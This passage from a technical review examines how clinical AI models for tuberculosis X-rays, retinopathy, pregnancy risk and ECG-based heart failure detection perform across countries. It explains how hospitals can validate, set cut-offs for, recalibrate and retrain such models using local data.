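These Ugandan figures also depend on an assumption. Sung and colleagues did not ask for sputum from the 43,886 of 52,835 people who scored below 0.1. They assumed that 0.1% of this group, or about 44 people, had tuberculosis, based on a separate Ugandan study that had tested everyone. If the true share were 0.3%, the estimated national rate, about 132 people would have had it. Sensitivity at the maker's cut-off would then fall from 79% to 66%, and the AUROC from 0.92 to 0.83. The Kenyan ECG study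 had a similar gap in testing, but its published sensitivity does not account for it.

The country a product comes from is a poor guide to how well it works. *Computer-aided detection of tuberculosis from chest radiographs in a tuberculosis prevalence survey* (Qin, Van der Walt and colleagues, 2024) tested 12 products on X-rays from 774 South Africans, 258 of whom had tuberculosis. The best two, with AUROCs near 0.9, came from South Korea and South Africa. Three others, with AUROCs below 0.8, came from South Korea, South Africa and Belgium. A company's location doesn't show where its training X-rays came from, but a local maker did not guarantee good results. The products generally did worst in older people, people with HIV and people who had had tuberculosis before.

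The 12 products also used their scales differently. Some manufacturers recommend the midpoint, 0.5, as the cut-off. JF CXR-2, a Chinese product, gave at least three-quarters of the people with tuberculosis a score of 0.82 or more, so a cut-off of 0.5 would catch most of them. ChestEye, a Lithuanian product, gave the same people a median score of 0.46, so the midpoint would miss more than half. ChestEye still had an AUROC above 0.8, so a different cut-off would fix much of the problem.

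Versions of one product can differ too. *Computer-aided detection pragmatic threshold calibration in TB active case finding* (Carnimeo, Phillips and colleagues, 2026) describes a programme in Manila that used version 7 of CAD4TB and settled on a cut-off of 32, about half the 61 that researchers had chosen for version 1.08 in Africa. Differences between the patients may explain some of that gap. Laboratory capacity also affected the choice in Manila, because the laboratory could process only about 30 samples a day from the programme. Over a year the team screened 14,739 people and found 633 cases of TB.

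Programmes now use the software on a large scale. *Smarter Healthcare, Unequal Outcomes?* (Naidoo, 2026) cites Stop TB Partnership figures showing that one South African programme had covered more than 450,000 people through 33 mobile clinics by December 2024. In June 2025 WHO approved six products after a further independent assessment (EATG, *WHO approves six software products for the computer-aided detection of TB*, 2025). WHO had invited manufacturers to submit their software because new products and versions had appeared since its first review.

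The approval covers a narrow task. WHO does not recommend the software for anyone under 15, and a person with a high score still needs a laboratory test before treatment. When WHO reviewed the first products, it had no data on whether they could distinguish tuberculosis from other lung diseases. A radiologist looking for tuberculosis may also notice a tumour, so a clinic that replaces the radiologist with the software could miss such incidental findings.

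### Eye photographs in Thai clinics

Diabetes can damage the retina, the light-sensitive layer at the back of the eye, and cause blindness unless doctors treat the damage in time. Google trained a model on retinal photographs from the United States and India to detect this damage, then introduced it in Thailand, an upper-middle-income country.

Beede, Baylor and colleagues (2020), in *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics for the Detection of Diabetic Retinopathy*, observed how nurses used the model in 11 Thai clinics. In the first six months it rejected 21% of 1,838 images as too poor to grade. Most of the clinics had no room that staff could darken, and bright light shrinks the pupil, which makes the photograph dim. The clinics had to refer patients with rejected images to a specialist, which could mean a long journey for someone with healthy eyes. Slow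 internet connections made the queues longer.

The model itself was accurate. *Real-time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning in a multisite national screening programme* (Ruamviboonsuk, Tiwari and colleagues, 2022) followed 7,651 patients at nine Thai primary care sites. For damage that threatened sight, the model had a sensitivity of 91.4% and a specificity of 95.4%. Retina specialists who read the same photographs had a sensitivity of 84.8% and almost the same specificity.

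Sensitivity and specificity describe only the images that a model grades, so they can stay high while a fifth of patients leave without a result. A hospital that read only the second study would therefore expect few problems when introducing the model. The Brazilian test of the Yale ECG model lost a similar share, 24% of its recordings. Hospitals should ask what share of all patients received a usable answer, as well as how often the answers were right.

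### A pregnancy-risk model in Nigeria

A study from southwestern Nigeria, published in the *Journal of Future Artificial Intelligence and Technologies*, tested a model that sorts pregnant women by their risk of complications. *Asian AI models fail in Nigerian maternal care* (Yesil, 2026) summarises the results.

The model uses simple measurements that a nurse can take, including age, blood pressure, heart rate, blood glucose and body temperature. It uses logistic regression to combine the predictions of three other machine-learning methods. The researchers trained it on public datasets from Asia and tested it on 382 records from three Nigerian hospitals.

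| Measure | Internal test | Nigeria |
|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.964 | 0.865 |
| Sensitivity when specificity is 80% | 95.7% | 74.5% |
| Average gap between predicted and actual risk | 4.5 points | 23.4 points |

The Mayo Clinic's ECG model achieved an AUROC of about 0.865 in Uganda, which is too high to call a failure. The results in the other two rows are more worrying. At the same rate of false alarms, the model would miss about 25 of every 100 high-risk women in Nigeria, compared with four in the internal test. The predicted percentages were too inaccurate for a midwife to use without adjustment, although Yesil reports that simple recalibration helped.

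The model did worst among women in the top third for blood glucose. Its AUROC was 0.581, with a plausible range of 0.43 to 0.73, so it may have been no better than guessing. It wrongly flagged two-thirds of the women in this group who were not at high risk. The group contained at most about 130 women, so the exact figures are uncertain. Yesil describes the group as diabetic, but being in the top third of patients for blood glucose is not a diagnosis of diabetes.

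This loss is hard to attribute to a move from rich patients to poor ones. The researchers also trained models on single datasets and tested each in Nigeria. The model trained on a widely used dataset from the Kaggle and UCI websites had an AUROC of 0.920, and the one trained on a dataset from the Mendeley website had an AUROC of 0.816. That difference of 0.10 is as large as the whole fall between the internal test and Nigeria. The Kaggle and UCI data describe 1,014 women from rural areas of Bangladesh, a lower-middle-income country like Nigeria.

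Poor data may have made the internal result look too good. The researchers removed 1,987 duplicate records, more than the 1,524 outside records they later used. If duplicates are left in, the same woman can appear in both the training data and the test data, so the model is tested on a case it was trained on. Many published scores for models built on these public datasets may be inflated in this way. Differing definitions may also have contributed to the fall, because "high risk" is partly a matter of judgement and a hospital in Nigeria may define it differently from a clinic in Bangladesh.

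Yesil also reports that logistic regression alone kept its accuracy across borders better than the complex combination did. A complex model can fit patterns in its training data that do not exist elsewhere, and its complexity adds little when there are only a handful of measurements per patient.

### A language model in Nairobi clinics

Language models usually advise a clinician instead of producing a score. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) describes the largest early test in a poorer country, at Penda Health, a chain of primary care clinics in Nairobi. Penda connected OpenAI's GPT-4o to its electronic records. The model read the clinician's notes during a visit and displayed a warning if it detected a likely mistake.

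The study covered 39,849 visits at 15 clinics, where some clinicians had the tool and others did not. Independent doctors reviewed a sample of the records and found that clinicians with the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors than those without it. When the clinics later asked patients how they were, there was no clear difference between the two groups. The study therefore shows that clinicians' recorded decisions were better with the tool, but not whether patients recovered faster.

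OpenAI took part in the research, and Penda already had electronic records, reliable internet connections and managers who encouraged staff to use the tool. A clinic that keeps paper notes could not install it. The study used GPT-4o, which is well behind the best models of late 2026, so it probably understates what a current model could do in the same clinics.

Nobody ran a matching study in an American clinic, so the result can't be used to calculate how much accuracy the model lost in Kenya. That hardly mattered to Penda, which needed to know whether its own clinicians worked better with the tool than without it. A local comparison tested that directly.

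### How far these lessons carry over to ECG models

The tuberculosis results resemble the ECG results most closely. In both fields, good models ranked people well in new countries but missed many cases at the maker's cut-off, especially in people who felt healthy. Earlier illness also caused errors in both kinds of model. Healed tuberculosis can leave lung scars that look like active disease, and Chagas disease leaves conduction faults that an ECG model may misclassify as weak pumping.

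The evidence for tuberculosis software is much stronger than the evidence for models that detect left ventricular systolic dysfunction (LVSD). The Ugandan test of qXR included 382 people with confirmed tuberculosis, while the Ugandan test of the Mayo ECG model included 26 people with LVSD. Qin and colleagues compared 12 products on the same South African X-rays and did not give the developers access to the images. The LVSD studies in Kenya, Uganda and Brazil each tested a single model, with its developer or seller involved.

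Tuberculosis is also an easier target in that one family of bacteria causes it everywhere, and a laboratory can detect the bacteria in sputum. LVSD has no single cause and no test as clear-cut. Good results for tuberculosis software in Uganda therefore only weakly support using an ECG model there.

The type of follow-up test also matters in practice. In Manila, staff collected sputum at the screening site, and the laboratory tested 98% of the people the software had referred. A patient with a positive ECG needs an echocardiogram, which has to be done in person rather than on a sample sent to a laboratory.

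## Testing a model locally and choosing its cut-off

Published studies can help a hospital choose a model to try, but the hospital needs to test the model on its own patients to find out how many cases the model misses there. Few published models have had even one outside test. Marconi and Cabitza (2025), in *Show and tell*, searched nine leading medical informatics journals and found that 3.7% of the machine-learning articles from 2010 to 2023 mentioned external validation. They searched titles, abstracts and keywords, so they will have missed some. Practice may be improving, since 232 of the 239 articles they found came from the last five years.

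Most of a local test is ordinary clinical work. The hospital decides what the model is for, runs it on suitable patients without showing anyone the results, and compares those results with echocardiograms. It then examines the errors in each patient group, sets a cut-off, and repeats the checks from time to time.

### Running the model without showing its results

The plan can start with one sentence, such as "adults over 40 at the blood pressure clinic will have an ECG, and anyone above the cut-off will have an echocardiogram within a month". Under that plan, the hospital should test the model on every patient over 40 who comes to that clinic over some weeks, not on heart-ward patients whose records happen to be complete. The hospital should also write down which ejection fraction counts as LVSD. A model trained to detect an ejection fraction of 35% or less will probably miss more people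 if the hospital counts everyone below 45% as having LVSD.

The cheapest way to test a model locally is to use old patient records. Otabor and colleagues tested the small Columbia model in Boston by linking stored ECGs to echocardiograms from the following year, so they didn't need to recruit anyone. But those patients had echocardiograms because a doctor had asked for them, and the researchers say their study was not a test of screening in the general population. A hospital that wants to test a model for screening people who feel well has to record new ECGs.

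In a **silent trial**, also called shadow mode, the model reads each new ECG but nobody treating the patient sees the score. *Systematic prioritisation of AI-detected chest X-ray abnormalities for optimised lung cancer detection* describes a silent trial of chest X-ray software in Britain's National Health Service. The hospital trust was able to approve the trial as a service evaluation because the software could not affect anyone's care. The team used the results to choose the software's settings.

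Silent trials have no formal guidelines. *A scoping review of silent trials for medical artificial intelligence* covers 75 of them, published from 2015 to 2025. Nearly all reported technical measures such as the AUROC, but far fewer described checking the model's answers against a clinical reference on site. According to Adelaide University's *Calls for global guidelines for safer AI use in medicine* (2026), the international project CANAIRI is writing guidance, and its leader, Melissa McCradden, wants silent trials to be mandatory before hospitals adopt AI.

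*Artificial Intelligence for Precision Antiarrhythmic Drug Therapy in Atrial Fibrillation* recommends using the silent phase to measure delays, missing data and how often the model is run on patients it was not built for, in addition to accuracy. For AI-ECG, that includes counting every patient whose recording the software rejects.

The echocardiograms used to test a model need as much care as the model. *Operational performance of the 2023 World Heart Federation screening criteria* (Rwebembera, Spaziani and colleagues, 2026) is a good example, although it tested nurses with handheld scanners and not AI. Ugandan children being screened for rheumatic heart disease had a full echocardiogram on the same day as the nurse's scan. Experts read it without knowing what the nurse had found, and at least two members of a seven-person panel judged each case. Few hospitals could do this. However, when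 the researchers used one expert's reading per child instead, the estimated sensitivity of the nurses' screening changed little, from 60.0% to 55.6%, though the single readers diagnosed 151 children and the panel only 122.

A patient whose echocardiogram report has a blank field may still have heart disease. In the Boston records, staff had filled in the field for the severity of aortic stenosis in only 11.5% of echocardiograms. Otabor and colleagues checked the measurements and found 278 people with the disease among those with a blank field, about 12% of all the cases in their study.

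A silent trial hides only the model's score. If the echocardiogram shows LVSD, the patient needs to know and to start treatment, whatever the score was.

### How many patients to test

How precisely a test can measure sensitivity depends on the number of people with LVSD in it, not on the total number of patients. Whittle, Ensor and colleagues (2025), in *Extended sample size calculations for evaluation of prediction models using a threshold*, give this formula for the total, *N*:

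*N* = *Se*(1 − *Se*) / (SE² × *π*)

Here *Se* is the sensitivity the hospital expects, *π* is the share of patients with the disease, and SE is the standard error, which measures how much the result typically varies by chance. Whittle and colleagues suggest aiming for a 95% confidence interval no more than 10 percentage points wide, or 5 points either side of the estimate. That requires a standard error of at most 0.05/1.96, or 0.0255.

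If sensitivity is near 90%, a hospital needs about 139 people with LVSD (0.9 × 0.1 / 0.0255²). To find that many, it would have to test about 990 patients if 14.1% of them have LVSD, as in the scanned group in Kenya, about 2,800 if 5% have it, and about 23,000 if 0.6% have it, as in the Russian study.

Other measures need different numbers of patients. With the Kenyan figures, estimating the positive predictive value to within 5 points takes about 1,200. To check whether the model predicts roughly the right total number of cases, about 610 patients are enough to estimate the ratio of observed to predicted cases to within about 20% when 14.1% have LVSD. When 5% do, it takes about 1,900.

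An older rule of thumb, from Collins, Ogundimu and Altman (2015) in *Sample size considerations for the external validation of a multivariable prognostic model*, is to include at least 100 people with the disease and ideally 200. Riley, in *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 3)*, advises calculating the sample size for the particular model and setting instead.

Smaller tests can still be worth running, because rejecting a bad cut-off takes far fewer cases than approving a good one. The Russian study had only 26 cases, so the 95% confidence interval for sensitivity was very wide, from 11.6% to 47.8%, but even the top of that range is too low for screening. If the model had caught 24 of the 26, the hospital would have had a reason to continue the test but not yet to rely on the model.

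### When only some patients get a scan

If a hospital can't scan 2,800 people and scans only those the model flags, it can't count the cases the model missed. If it also scans a few of the others and calculates sensitivity and specificity from everyone scanned, sensitivity will usually be too high and specificity too low, as *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology* explains. This error is called **partial verification bias**.

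The Ugandan study shows how large the bias can be. Every child with a positive handheld scan had a full echocardiogram, but only a random sample of the others did. The table leaves out 21 children who had some other heart disease.

| Handheld scan | Children | Had a full echocardiogram | Rheumatic heart disease found | Estimated cases among all children |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 503 | 503 | 98 | 98 |
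| Negative | 10,656 | 3,299 | 24 | 78 |
| Total | 11,159 | 3,802 | 122 | 176 |

Among the children who had a full echocardiogram, the nurses had caught 98 of 122 cases, a sensitivity of 80%. But each child in this sample whom the nurses had screened as negative represents 3.2 such children in the programme (10,656 / 3,299). The 24 missed cases therefore represent about 78, and sensitivity falls to 98 out of 176, or 56%. Specificity rises from 89% to 96% because the full programme included many more healthy children whom the nurses had correctly cleared.

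This hand calculation is the simplest form of a standard correction by the statisticians Begg and Greenes. *Adjusting for verification bias in diagnostic accuracy measures* discusses both this correction and multiple imputation, the method Rwebembera and colleagues used. They had a computer fill in the missing diagnoses 70 times, using each child's handheld result, age, sex, weight and school class, and then combined the 70 results. Their estimate of 60.0% is a little higher than the hand-calculated one, probably because the children without a full echocardiogram were about a year younger on average and so less likely to have the disease.

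Scanning only a sample of patients requires fewer scans but makes the estimate less precise. The study found 122 cases, close to the 139 in the earlier calculation, yet the confidence interval for sensitivity ran from 46.6% to 73.5%. The estimate depends heavily on 24 missed cases, each of which represents several others. A hospital that plans to scan only a sample should therefore include more patients than the formula gives.

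Both corrections depend on knowing why some patients had no scan. *Missing values and inconclusive results in diagnostic studies* notes that this may be possible when researchers plan the sampling in advance. If doctors instead scan whichever unflagged patients seem breathless, nobody can calculate how many unscanned patients each missed case represents. A workable plan for LVSD is to scan everyone the model flags and a random one in four of the rest. The invitation list should mix the two groups so that invitations don't reveal the score.

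Everyone in the sample should have the same reference test. In an American study of lung scans for blood clots, 131 patients had normal or nearly normal results, but only 57 of them had the X-ray test that served as the reference. The researchers judged the other 74 by whether signs of a clot appeared later. Similarly, giving flagged patients in an AI-ECG trial an echocardiogram but only checking the others' notes for heart failure would make the model look better than it is.

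### The Mayo model in Russia

The Russian test of the Mayo model largely avoided partial verification. It used data from the Know Your Heart study, which gave a random sample of adults aged 35 to 69 both an ECG and an echocardiogram, whether or not they felt ill. Of 4,647 participants, 4,277 had usable results from both.

At the original cut-off of 0.256, the model had an accuracy of 97.0%, a specificity of 97.4% and a sensitivity of 26.9%. A reader can work out from these three figures how rare LVSD was, because accuracy is an average of sensitivity and specificity, weighted by the shares of sick and healthy people:

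accuracy = *π* × sensitivity + (1 − *π*) × specificity

0.970 = 0.269*π* + 0.974(1 − *π*)

The solution is *π* = 0.004/0.705, or about 0.6%, which matches the 26 cases among 4,277 people. Rounding in the published figures could not raise it above 1%. A program that labelled everyone healthy would have found no cases, but it would have been right about 4,251 of the 4,277 people. Its accuracy would have been 99.4%, more than two percentage points higher than the model's.

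Attia and colleagues also reported results at four lower cut-offs. The last column is the number of scans needed to find one case if the hospital scans everyone the model flags.

| Cut-off | People flagged | Cases found (of 26) | Specificity | Scans per case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.256 | 118 (3%) | 7 | 97.4% | 17 |
| 0.0239 | 1,131 (26%) | 19 | 73.8% | 60 |
| 0.0180 | 1,413 (33%) | 21 | 67.3% | 67 |
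| 0.0163 | 1,543 (36%) | 22 | 64.2% | 70 |
| 0.0127 | 1,866 (44%) | 24 | 56.7% | 78 |

Scanning everyone would take 165 scans per case, so the model helped at every cut-off. But lowering the cut-off from 0.0239 to 0.0127 takes 735 more scans to find five more people, or 147 for each extra person.

The researchers chose 0.0163 because it gave the highest sum of sensitivity and specificity, a common rule called Youden's index. This rule gives equal weight to sensitivity and specificity, so with 26 sick people and 4,251 healthy ones, one missed case counts as much as about 163 false alarms. A hospital might accept that trade-off, but it should do so knowingly. The cut-off was also uncertain. When the researchers recalculated it on 1,000 random resamples of their data, the 95% range was 0.013 to 0.040.

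*Recalibrating binary probabilistic classifiers* (2025) explains that a change in disease frequency alone does not change the AUROC, so something else must have lowered it in Russia. Attia and colleagues suggest milder disease in people who had not sought care, Hungarian-made ECG machines that filtered the signal differently, and variation between echocardiograms. Milder disease seems the most likely cause, because changing the recording length or the method of measuring ejection fraction made no appreciable difference to the results. The Mayo Clinic has licensed the model to Eko, a maker of digital stethoscopes, and several of the researchers may profit from the license.

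### What a positive result means locally

Predictive values depend on how common the disease is, so a hospital should calculate them for its own patients. The table shows this for 1,000 patients at two frequencies of LVSD, using the Kenyan results that UT Southwestern reported (95.6% sensitivity and 79.4% specificity).

| Per 1,000 patients | 14.1% have LVSD | 2% have LVSD |
|---|---|---|
| True alarms | 135 | 19 |
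| False alarms | 177 | 202 |
| Missed cases | 6 | 1 |
| Correctly cleared | 682 | 778 |
| Positive predictive value | 43% | 9% |
| Negative predictive value | 99.1% | 99.9% |

In the 2% group, the hospital does about 70% as many scans (221 instead of 312) but finds only a seventh as many cases. The negative predictive value goes up only because fewer patients have the disease.

The 2% column is a starting point. Sensitivity may be lower where cases are milder, while specificity may be higher in healthier people, who have fewer of the other heart problems that can set off the model. *Artificial Intelligence–Driven Electrocardiogram Screening for Asymptomatic Left Ventricular Systolic Dysfunction* (Rhee, Kang and colleagues, 2026) reports a test of the same company's model at a South Korean health-screening centre. *Reply* (Lee, Kwon and colleagues, 2026), part of a later exchange of letters,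 says that only 16.4% of the people wrongly flagged there were entirely normal. In Kenya, old heart attacks and atrial fibrillation were more common among people the model wrongly flagged than among those it correctly cleared. Some "false" alarms may therefore lead to a useful diagnosis, and a hospital should record what else the scans find.

### Comparing groups of patients

A model can perform well overall but badly for one group of patients, so the hospital should report results separately for women and men, for age groups and for any other group it has reason to worry about. Lawal and colleagues define algorithmic bias as a difference in performance between groups of patients, but there are several ways to measure that difference.

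| Fairness measure | What it requires to be equal in every group |
|---|---|
| Demographic parity | The share of people flagged |
| Equal opportunity | Sensitivity |
| Equalised odds | Sensitivity and specificity |
| Predictive parity | Positive predictive value |
| Calibration within groups | The share who are sick among people given the same risk |

Demographic parity makes little sense for diagnosis, because a group with more disease should have more people flagged. The other measures all sound reasonable, but a model often cannot meet them together. The odds that a flagged person is sick depend on how common the disease is (*PPV* is the positive predictive value and *Sp* the specificity):

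*PPV*/(1 − *PPV*) = *π*/(1 − *π*) × *Se*/(1 − *Sp*)

If a model has the same sensitivity and specificity in two groups with different values of *π*, its predictive values must differ between them. Suppose the two columns of the previous table describe two groups in one hospital: older outpatients, 14.1% of whom have LVSD, and women at the maternity clinic, 2% of whom do. The model satisfies equalised odds, but its alarms are correct 43% of the time for the outpatients and 9% of the time for the women, so most of the women it flags would have a scan they did not need.

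The hospital could try to even this out with a higher cut-off for the women. Suppose that lowers sensitivity to 67% and raises specificity to 98.2%. Of 1,000 women, the model would correctly flag about 13 and wrongly flag about 18, so the predictive value would roughly match that of the outpatients. But it would miss a third of the women with LVSD, compared with 4% of the outpatients who have it. Changing the cut-off can't match both sensitivity and predictive value, because that would take a specificity of 97.4% at the original sensitivity, which requires a model that better separates women with LVSD from those without it.

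For LVSD screening, equal sensitivity is usually the better aim, because an unnecessary ultrasound scan does little harm and a missed case may go untreated. The case for it is weaker where scanners are so scarce that each false alarm takes a scan away from someone who is ill. The hospital should choose its main measure before seeing the results, or it may pick whichever one makes the model look fair.

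Small groups are the practical obstacle to local testing. Measuring a sensitivity near 90% to within 5 percentage points takes about 139 people with LVSD in each group. If 2% of women have LVSD, finding that many cases means testing nearly 7,000 women. With 70 cases in each of two groups, a hospital could not reliably tell a sensitivity of 90% from one of 80%. In the Ugandan study, among children who later had a full echocardiogram, one nurse caught all ten cases she scanned, while another caught 67% of 36. Rwebembera and colleagues say that chance may explain the difference. A hospital with few cases in a group should publish the counts and the confidence interval, and not treat the lack of a clear difference as proof that the model is fair.

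### Choosing a cut-off when scans are limited

Lee and colleagues, whose affiliations include the company that sells the model tested in Kenya, write that hospitals should set the model's cut-off using local data. They report that the model ranked patients almost as well in Kenya as in development, but that the cut-off did not carry over in the same way.

The number of available scans often determines the cut-off. The hospital works out how many scans it has left each week after scanning the patients doctors refer for symptoms. It then ranks the scores from the silent trial and sets the cut-off so that the expected number of flagged patients is no more than the number of spare scans. If a clinic records 100 ECGs a week and has 15 spare scans, the cut-off is the score that 15% of its patients exceed.

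The number flagged also depends on which patients have the ECG. At the manufacturer's cut-off, the model flagged 9.9% of low-risk participants in Kenya and 32.0% of participants there with known cardiovascular disease, according to the European Society of Cardiology (2025). A clinic that scans every flagged patient would therefore need about 10 scans per 100 patients if its patients were like the first group, and 32 if they were like the second.

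The number of flagged patients will also vary by chance. In the clinic with 15 spare scans, it would reach 19 or more in about one week in six. The hospital can set the cut-off slightly higher to keep some scans in reserve, or keep a waiting list ordered by score.

In the Russian data, a programme with about 1,400 scans available could use the cut-off of 0.0180 and find 21 of the 26 cases. Scanning the same number of people at random would find about nine. Otabor and colleagues also compared their model with random order, because the Boston records did not show the order in which doctors had referred patients. Random order is a weak comparison, since doctors already try to scan the sickest people first. A hospital can make a stricter comparison by checking how many cases its present referral system finds with the same number of scans.

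A hospital with more scanners can instead decide how many scans it is willing to do to find one case. If it would do up to 20, it should scan everyone whose predicted risk is at least 1 in 20, or 5%. This works only if about 5% of its patients with a predicted risk of 5% have the condition.

Whichever method it uses, the hospital should check the cut-off on patients whose data were not used to choose it. The simplest way is to choose the cut-off using the first half of the silent trial and test it on the second half.

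### Correcting the predicted risks

Many AI-ECG studies do not report whether the predicted risks are right. *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Electrocardiography for Prediction of Sudden Cardiac Death* found that only 3 of 20 studies reported calibration. A hospital can check it in the silent trial and correct the risks without touching the model itself. The usual method, **logistic recalibration**, replaces each predicted risk *p* with a new one, *p*′:

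logit(*p*′) = *a* + *b* × logit(*p*)

Standard statistical software finds the values of *a* and *b* that best fit the local patients. Changing *a* moves all the risks up or down, and changing *b* alters their spread. *K-CVD as the Best-Calibrated ASCVD Risk Equation Among Three Country-Specific Equations* explains that a *b* below 1 pulls in predictions that were too extreme, while a *b* above 1 spreads out predictions that were too close together. For instance, with *a* = −1.5 and *b* = 0.5, a predicted risk of 90% becomes 40%, and one of 50% becomes 18%.

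Sometimes it is enough to adjust *a* and leave *b* at 1. *External validation of a paediatric Smart triage model* reports this adjustment for a model that sorts sick children by urgency in two Kenyan hospitals. The right choice can vary even within one product, as it did for the small Columbia model. In Boston, the best value of *b* was 1.15 for a low ejection fraction, close enough to 1 that adjusting *a* alone would make most of the correction. For a leaking pulmonary valve it was 0.56, so adjusting *a* alone would leave the high risks too high and the low ones too low.

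If the only difference between two places is how common the disease is, a hospital can correct the risks with a formula based on Bayes' rule:

*p*′/(1 − *p*′) = *p*/(1 − *p*) × [*π*ₙ/(1 − *π*ₙ)] / [*π*ₒ/(1 − *π*ₒ)]

Here *π*ₒ is the old frequency of the disease and *π*ₙ the new one. The hospital multiplies the odds of disease by the ratio of the new prior odds to the old. Moving from 14.1% to 2% multiplies the odds by 0.124, so a risk of 43.2% becomes 8.6%. This matches the fall in positive predictive value in the earlier table. *Preventing dataset shift from breaking machine-learning biomarkers* (2021) notes that the correction also suits models whose developers added sick patients to the training data to balance it. The correction needs no local scans beyond those used to estimate the new frequency. However, a clear change in the AUROC, as in Russia, is a sign that this formula is not enough.

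Correcting the risks does not help a hospital find more cases, and the hospital may find fewer if it forgets to convert the cut-off. LVSD was much rarer in the Russian study than at the Mayo Clinic, so the formula lowers every score. A raw score of 0.256 becomes a risk of about 2.4%. A hospital that corrected the scores but kept 0.256 as its cut-off would flag only people with a raw score above about 0.83, and would probably miss more than the 19 cases the model missed before.

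Both formulas also keep patients in the same order (as long as *b* is positive), so they cannot help a model that ranks patients badly. *Artificial Intelligence–Enabled ECG for Diastolic Dysfunction in Congenital Heart Disease* reports an example. The model estimates whether pressure in the heart is too high in people born with heart defects. Its predicted risks were far too high until recalibration brought them close to the observed risks. But its AUROC was 0.86 in patients with disease of the left heart and only 0.54 in those whose right ventricle pumps blood to the body. In the second group, the average predicted risk may now be correct, but the model is barely better than chance at identifying which patients have high pressure. Improving the ranking requires retraining or a different model.

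Recalibration also needs enough cases. The South Korean screening study included only 32 people with LVSD, 0.054% of everyone tested, and Lee and colleagues considered that too few to judge calibration. A hospital with so few cases can still set a cut-off by the number of scans available, because this method uses only the model's ranking of patients.

### Repeating the checks after launch

A model that passes its local test can become less accurate later, for example when the hospital buys new ECG machines or a different group of patients starts to attend. Staff can watch for signs of this at no cost by recording each month the share of ECGs the software rejects and the share it flags, separately for each clinic and machine. If a clinic records 400 ECGs a month and the model usually flags 18%, the monthly figure will mostly vary between 14% and 22% by chance alone. A month at 25% is a reason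 to look for a changed filter setting, a software update or a change in patients.

The hospital cannot tell from these counts how many cases the model misses. It cannot tell from routine scan results either, because once doctors see the scores they will scan the flagged patients and few of the others, which brings back partial verification bias. The hospital therefore needs to keep scanning a small random sample of people the model has cleared.

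Suppose a clinic scans 300 patients the model cleared and finds no LVSD. The true share of cleared patients with LVSD is then probably below 1%, but how reassuring that is depends on how common LVSD is in the clinic. Where 14.1% of patients have it, there would be at most about 7 missed cases for every 135 found, so sensitivity would be about 95% or better. Where 2% have it, there could be about 8 missed cases for every 19 found, so sensitivity could be as low as 71%.

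The hospital needs to test each new version of the software, because versions can differ in accuracy and in what a given score means, as they have for tuberculosis software. If it has kept the digital ECGs and echocardiogram results from its silent trial, it can run the new version on the old recordings in an afternoon and compare the scores before switching.

There is little evidence on how often to repeat the full test. The review *Clinical AI Beyond Development* found many calls for clear ownership, reporting channels and rules for withdrawing a model, but few direct studies of how organisations monitor or retire models. A yearly check, with an extra one after any change of machine, software or patients, is a reasonable start. Before launch, the hospital should name the person who will run the checks and agree on the result that would make it stop using the model, such as a sensitivity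 below 80% in the random-sample check.

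## Adapting a model with local or multi-country data

If a model ranks local patients badly, a new cut-off or a risk correction cannot help, so someone has to train it further on local patients or build a new one. The table compares the options. For left ventricular systolic dysfunction (LVSD), a labelled patient is one who has had an echocardiogram.

| Option | What it requires | Do patient records leave the hospital? |
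|---|---|---|
| Use the model as is | Labelled patients to test it on | No, if the software runs on site |
| **Transfer learning** (continue training an existing model) | The model's internal numbers, labelled patients for training and testing, and someone able to train a model | No |
| Train a local model from scratch | The same, without the existing model but usually with more labelled patients | No |
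| Train one model on several countries' pooled data | Legal agreements, and matching variables and labels | Yes |
| **Federated learning** (hospitals train a shared model together) | The same agreements, plus working computers and connections at every hospital | No, only changes to the model |

A hospital can change the cut-off of any product that displays its score. Transfer learning, however, requires access to the network's weights, the adjustable numbers inside it, and a company may refuse to share them.

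Transfer learning between similar hospitals may improve a model only slightly. Yang, Soltan and Clifton (2022), in *Machine learning generalizability across healthcare settings*, moved models for detecting COVID-19 between four British hospital groups. Unchanged models had average AUROCs of 0.860 to 0.915, and transfer learning raised these by 0.007 to 0.020. Adjusting the cut-off recovered most of the sensitivity lost in the move, without retraining. A model trained on data from all four groups did no better than the unchanged models.

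### A British COVID-19 model in two Vietnamese hospitals

The Oxford team then tried the same approach in Vietnam, which the World Bank classed as lower-middle-income at the time. In *Generalizability assessment of AI models across hospitals*, Yang, Dung and colleagues (2024) tried to identify infected patients from the vital signs and blood tests recorded on arrival at hospital. They trained a small neural network on 701 patients infected in Oxford during the first wave and, for each, 20 pre-pandemic patients matched by age.

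The British and Vietnamese records had only 14 variables in common. The Vietnamese records lacked counts of eosinophils and basophils, two types of white blood cell that had been among the most useful predictors in Britain. Using only the 14 shared variables reduced the models' accuracy even in Britain, where their AUROCs at the four hospital groups were between 0.757 and 0.817, compared with 0.857 to 0.894 in earlier work with the full set.

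The team tested the network on 1,820 patients at the Hospital for Tropical Diseases in Ho Chi Minh City and 1,611 at the National Hospital for Tropical Diseases in Hanoi. The AUROC was 0.577 in Ho Chi Minh City and 0.515 in Hanoi, where the network did no better than guessing. In Ho Chi Minh City, sensitivity was 90.8% but specificity was only 13.9%, so the network flagged almost everyone. About 76% of the people it flagged had COVID-19, compared with 75% of all patients there. Of the roughly 190 people it did not flag, about two-thirds were infected.

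Yang and colleagues next tried filling in each Vietnamese patient's missing variables by blending the values of the most similar British patients. This raised the AUROCs only to 0.590 and 0.522. The method needs no extra blood tests, but it relies on the uncertain assumption that a Vietnamese patient's missing results resemble those of British patients with similar vital signs.

For transfer learning, the researchers took the earliest 40% of patients at one Vietnamese hospital, used half of them to continue training the British network, and used the other half to set the cut-off. In Ho Chi Minh City, each half had 364 patients. They tested the result on the later 60% of patients there and on everyone at the other hospital. For comparison, they trained networks from scratch on the same local patients.

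| Training data | AUROC in Ho Chi Minh City | AUROC in Hanoi |
|---|---|---|
| Britain only | 0.577 | 0.515 |
| Britain, then Ho Chi Minh City | 0.707 | 0.653 |
| Britain, then Hanoi | 0.656 | 0.650 |
| Ho Chi Minh City only | 0.664 | 0.639 |
| Hanoi only | 0.608 | 0.662 |

The first row covers all patients, while some of the other rows cover only the later ones. The unchanged network did slightly worse on those later patients alone (0.562 and 0.489), so easier test patients don't explain the gains.

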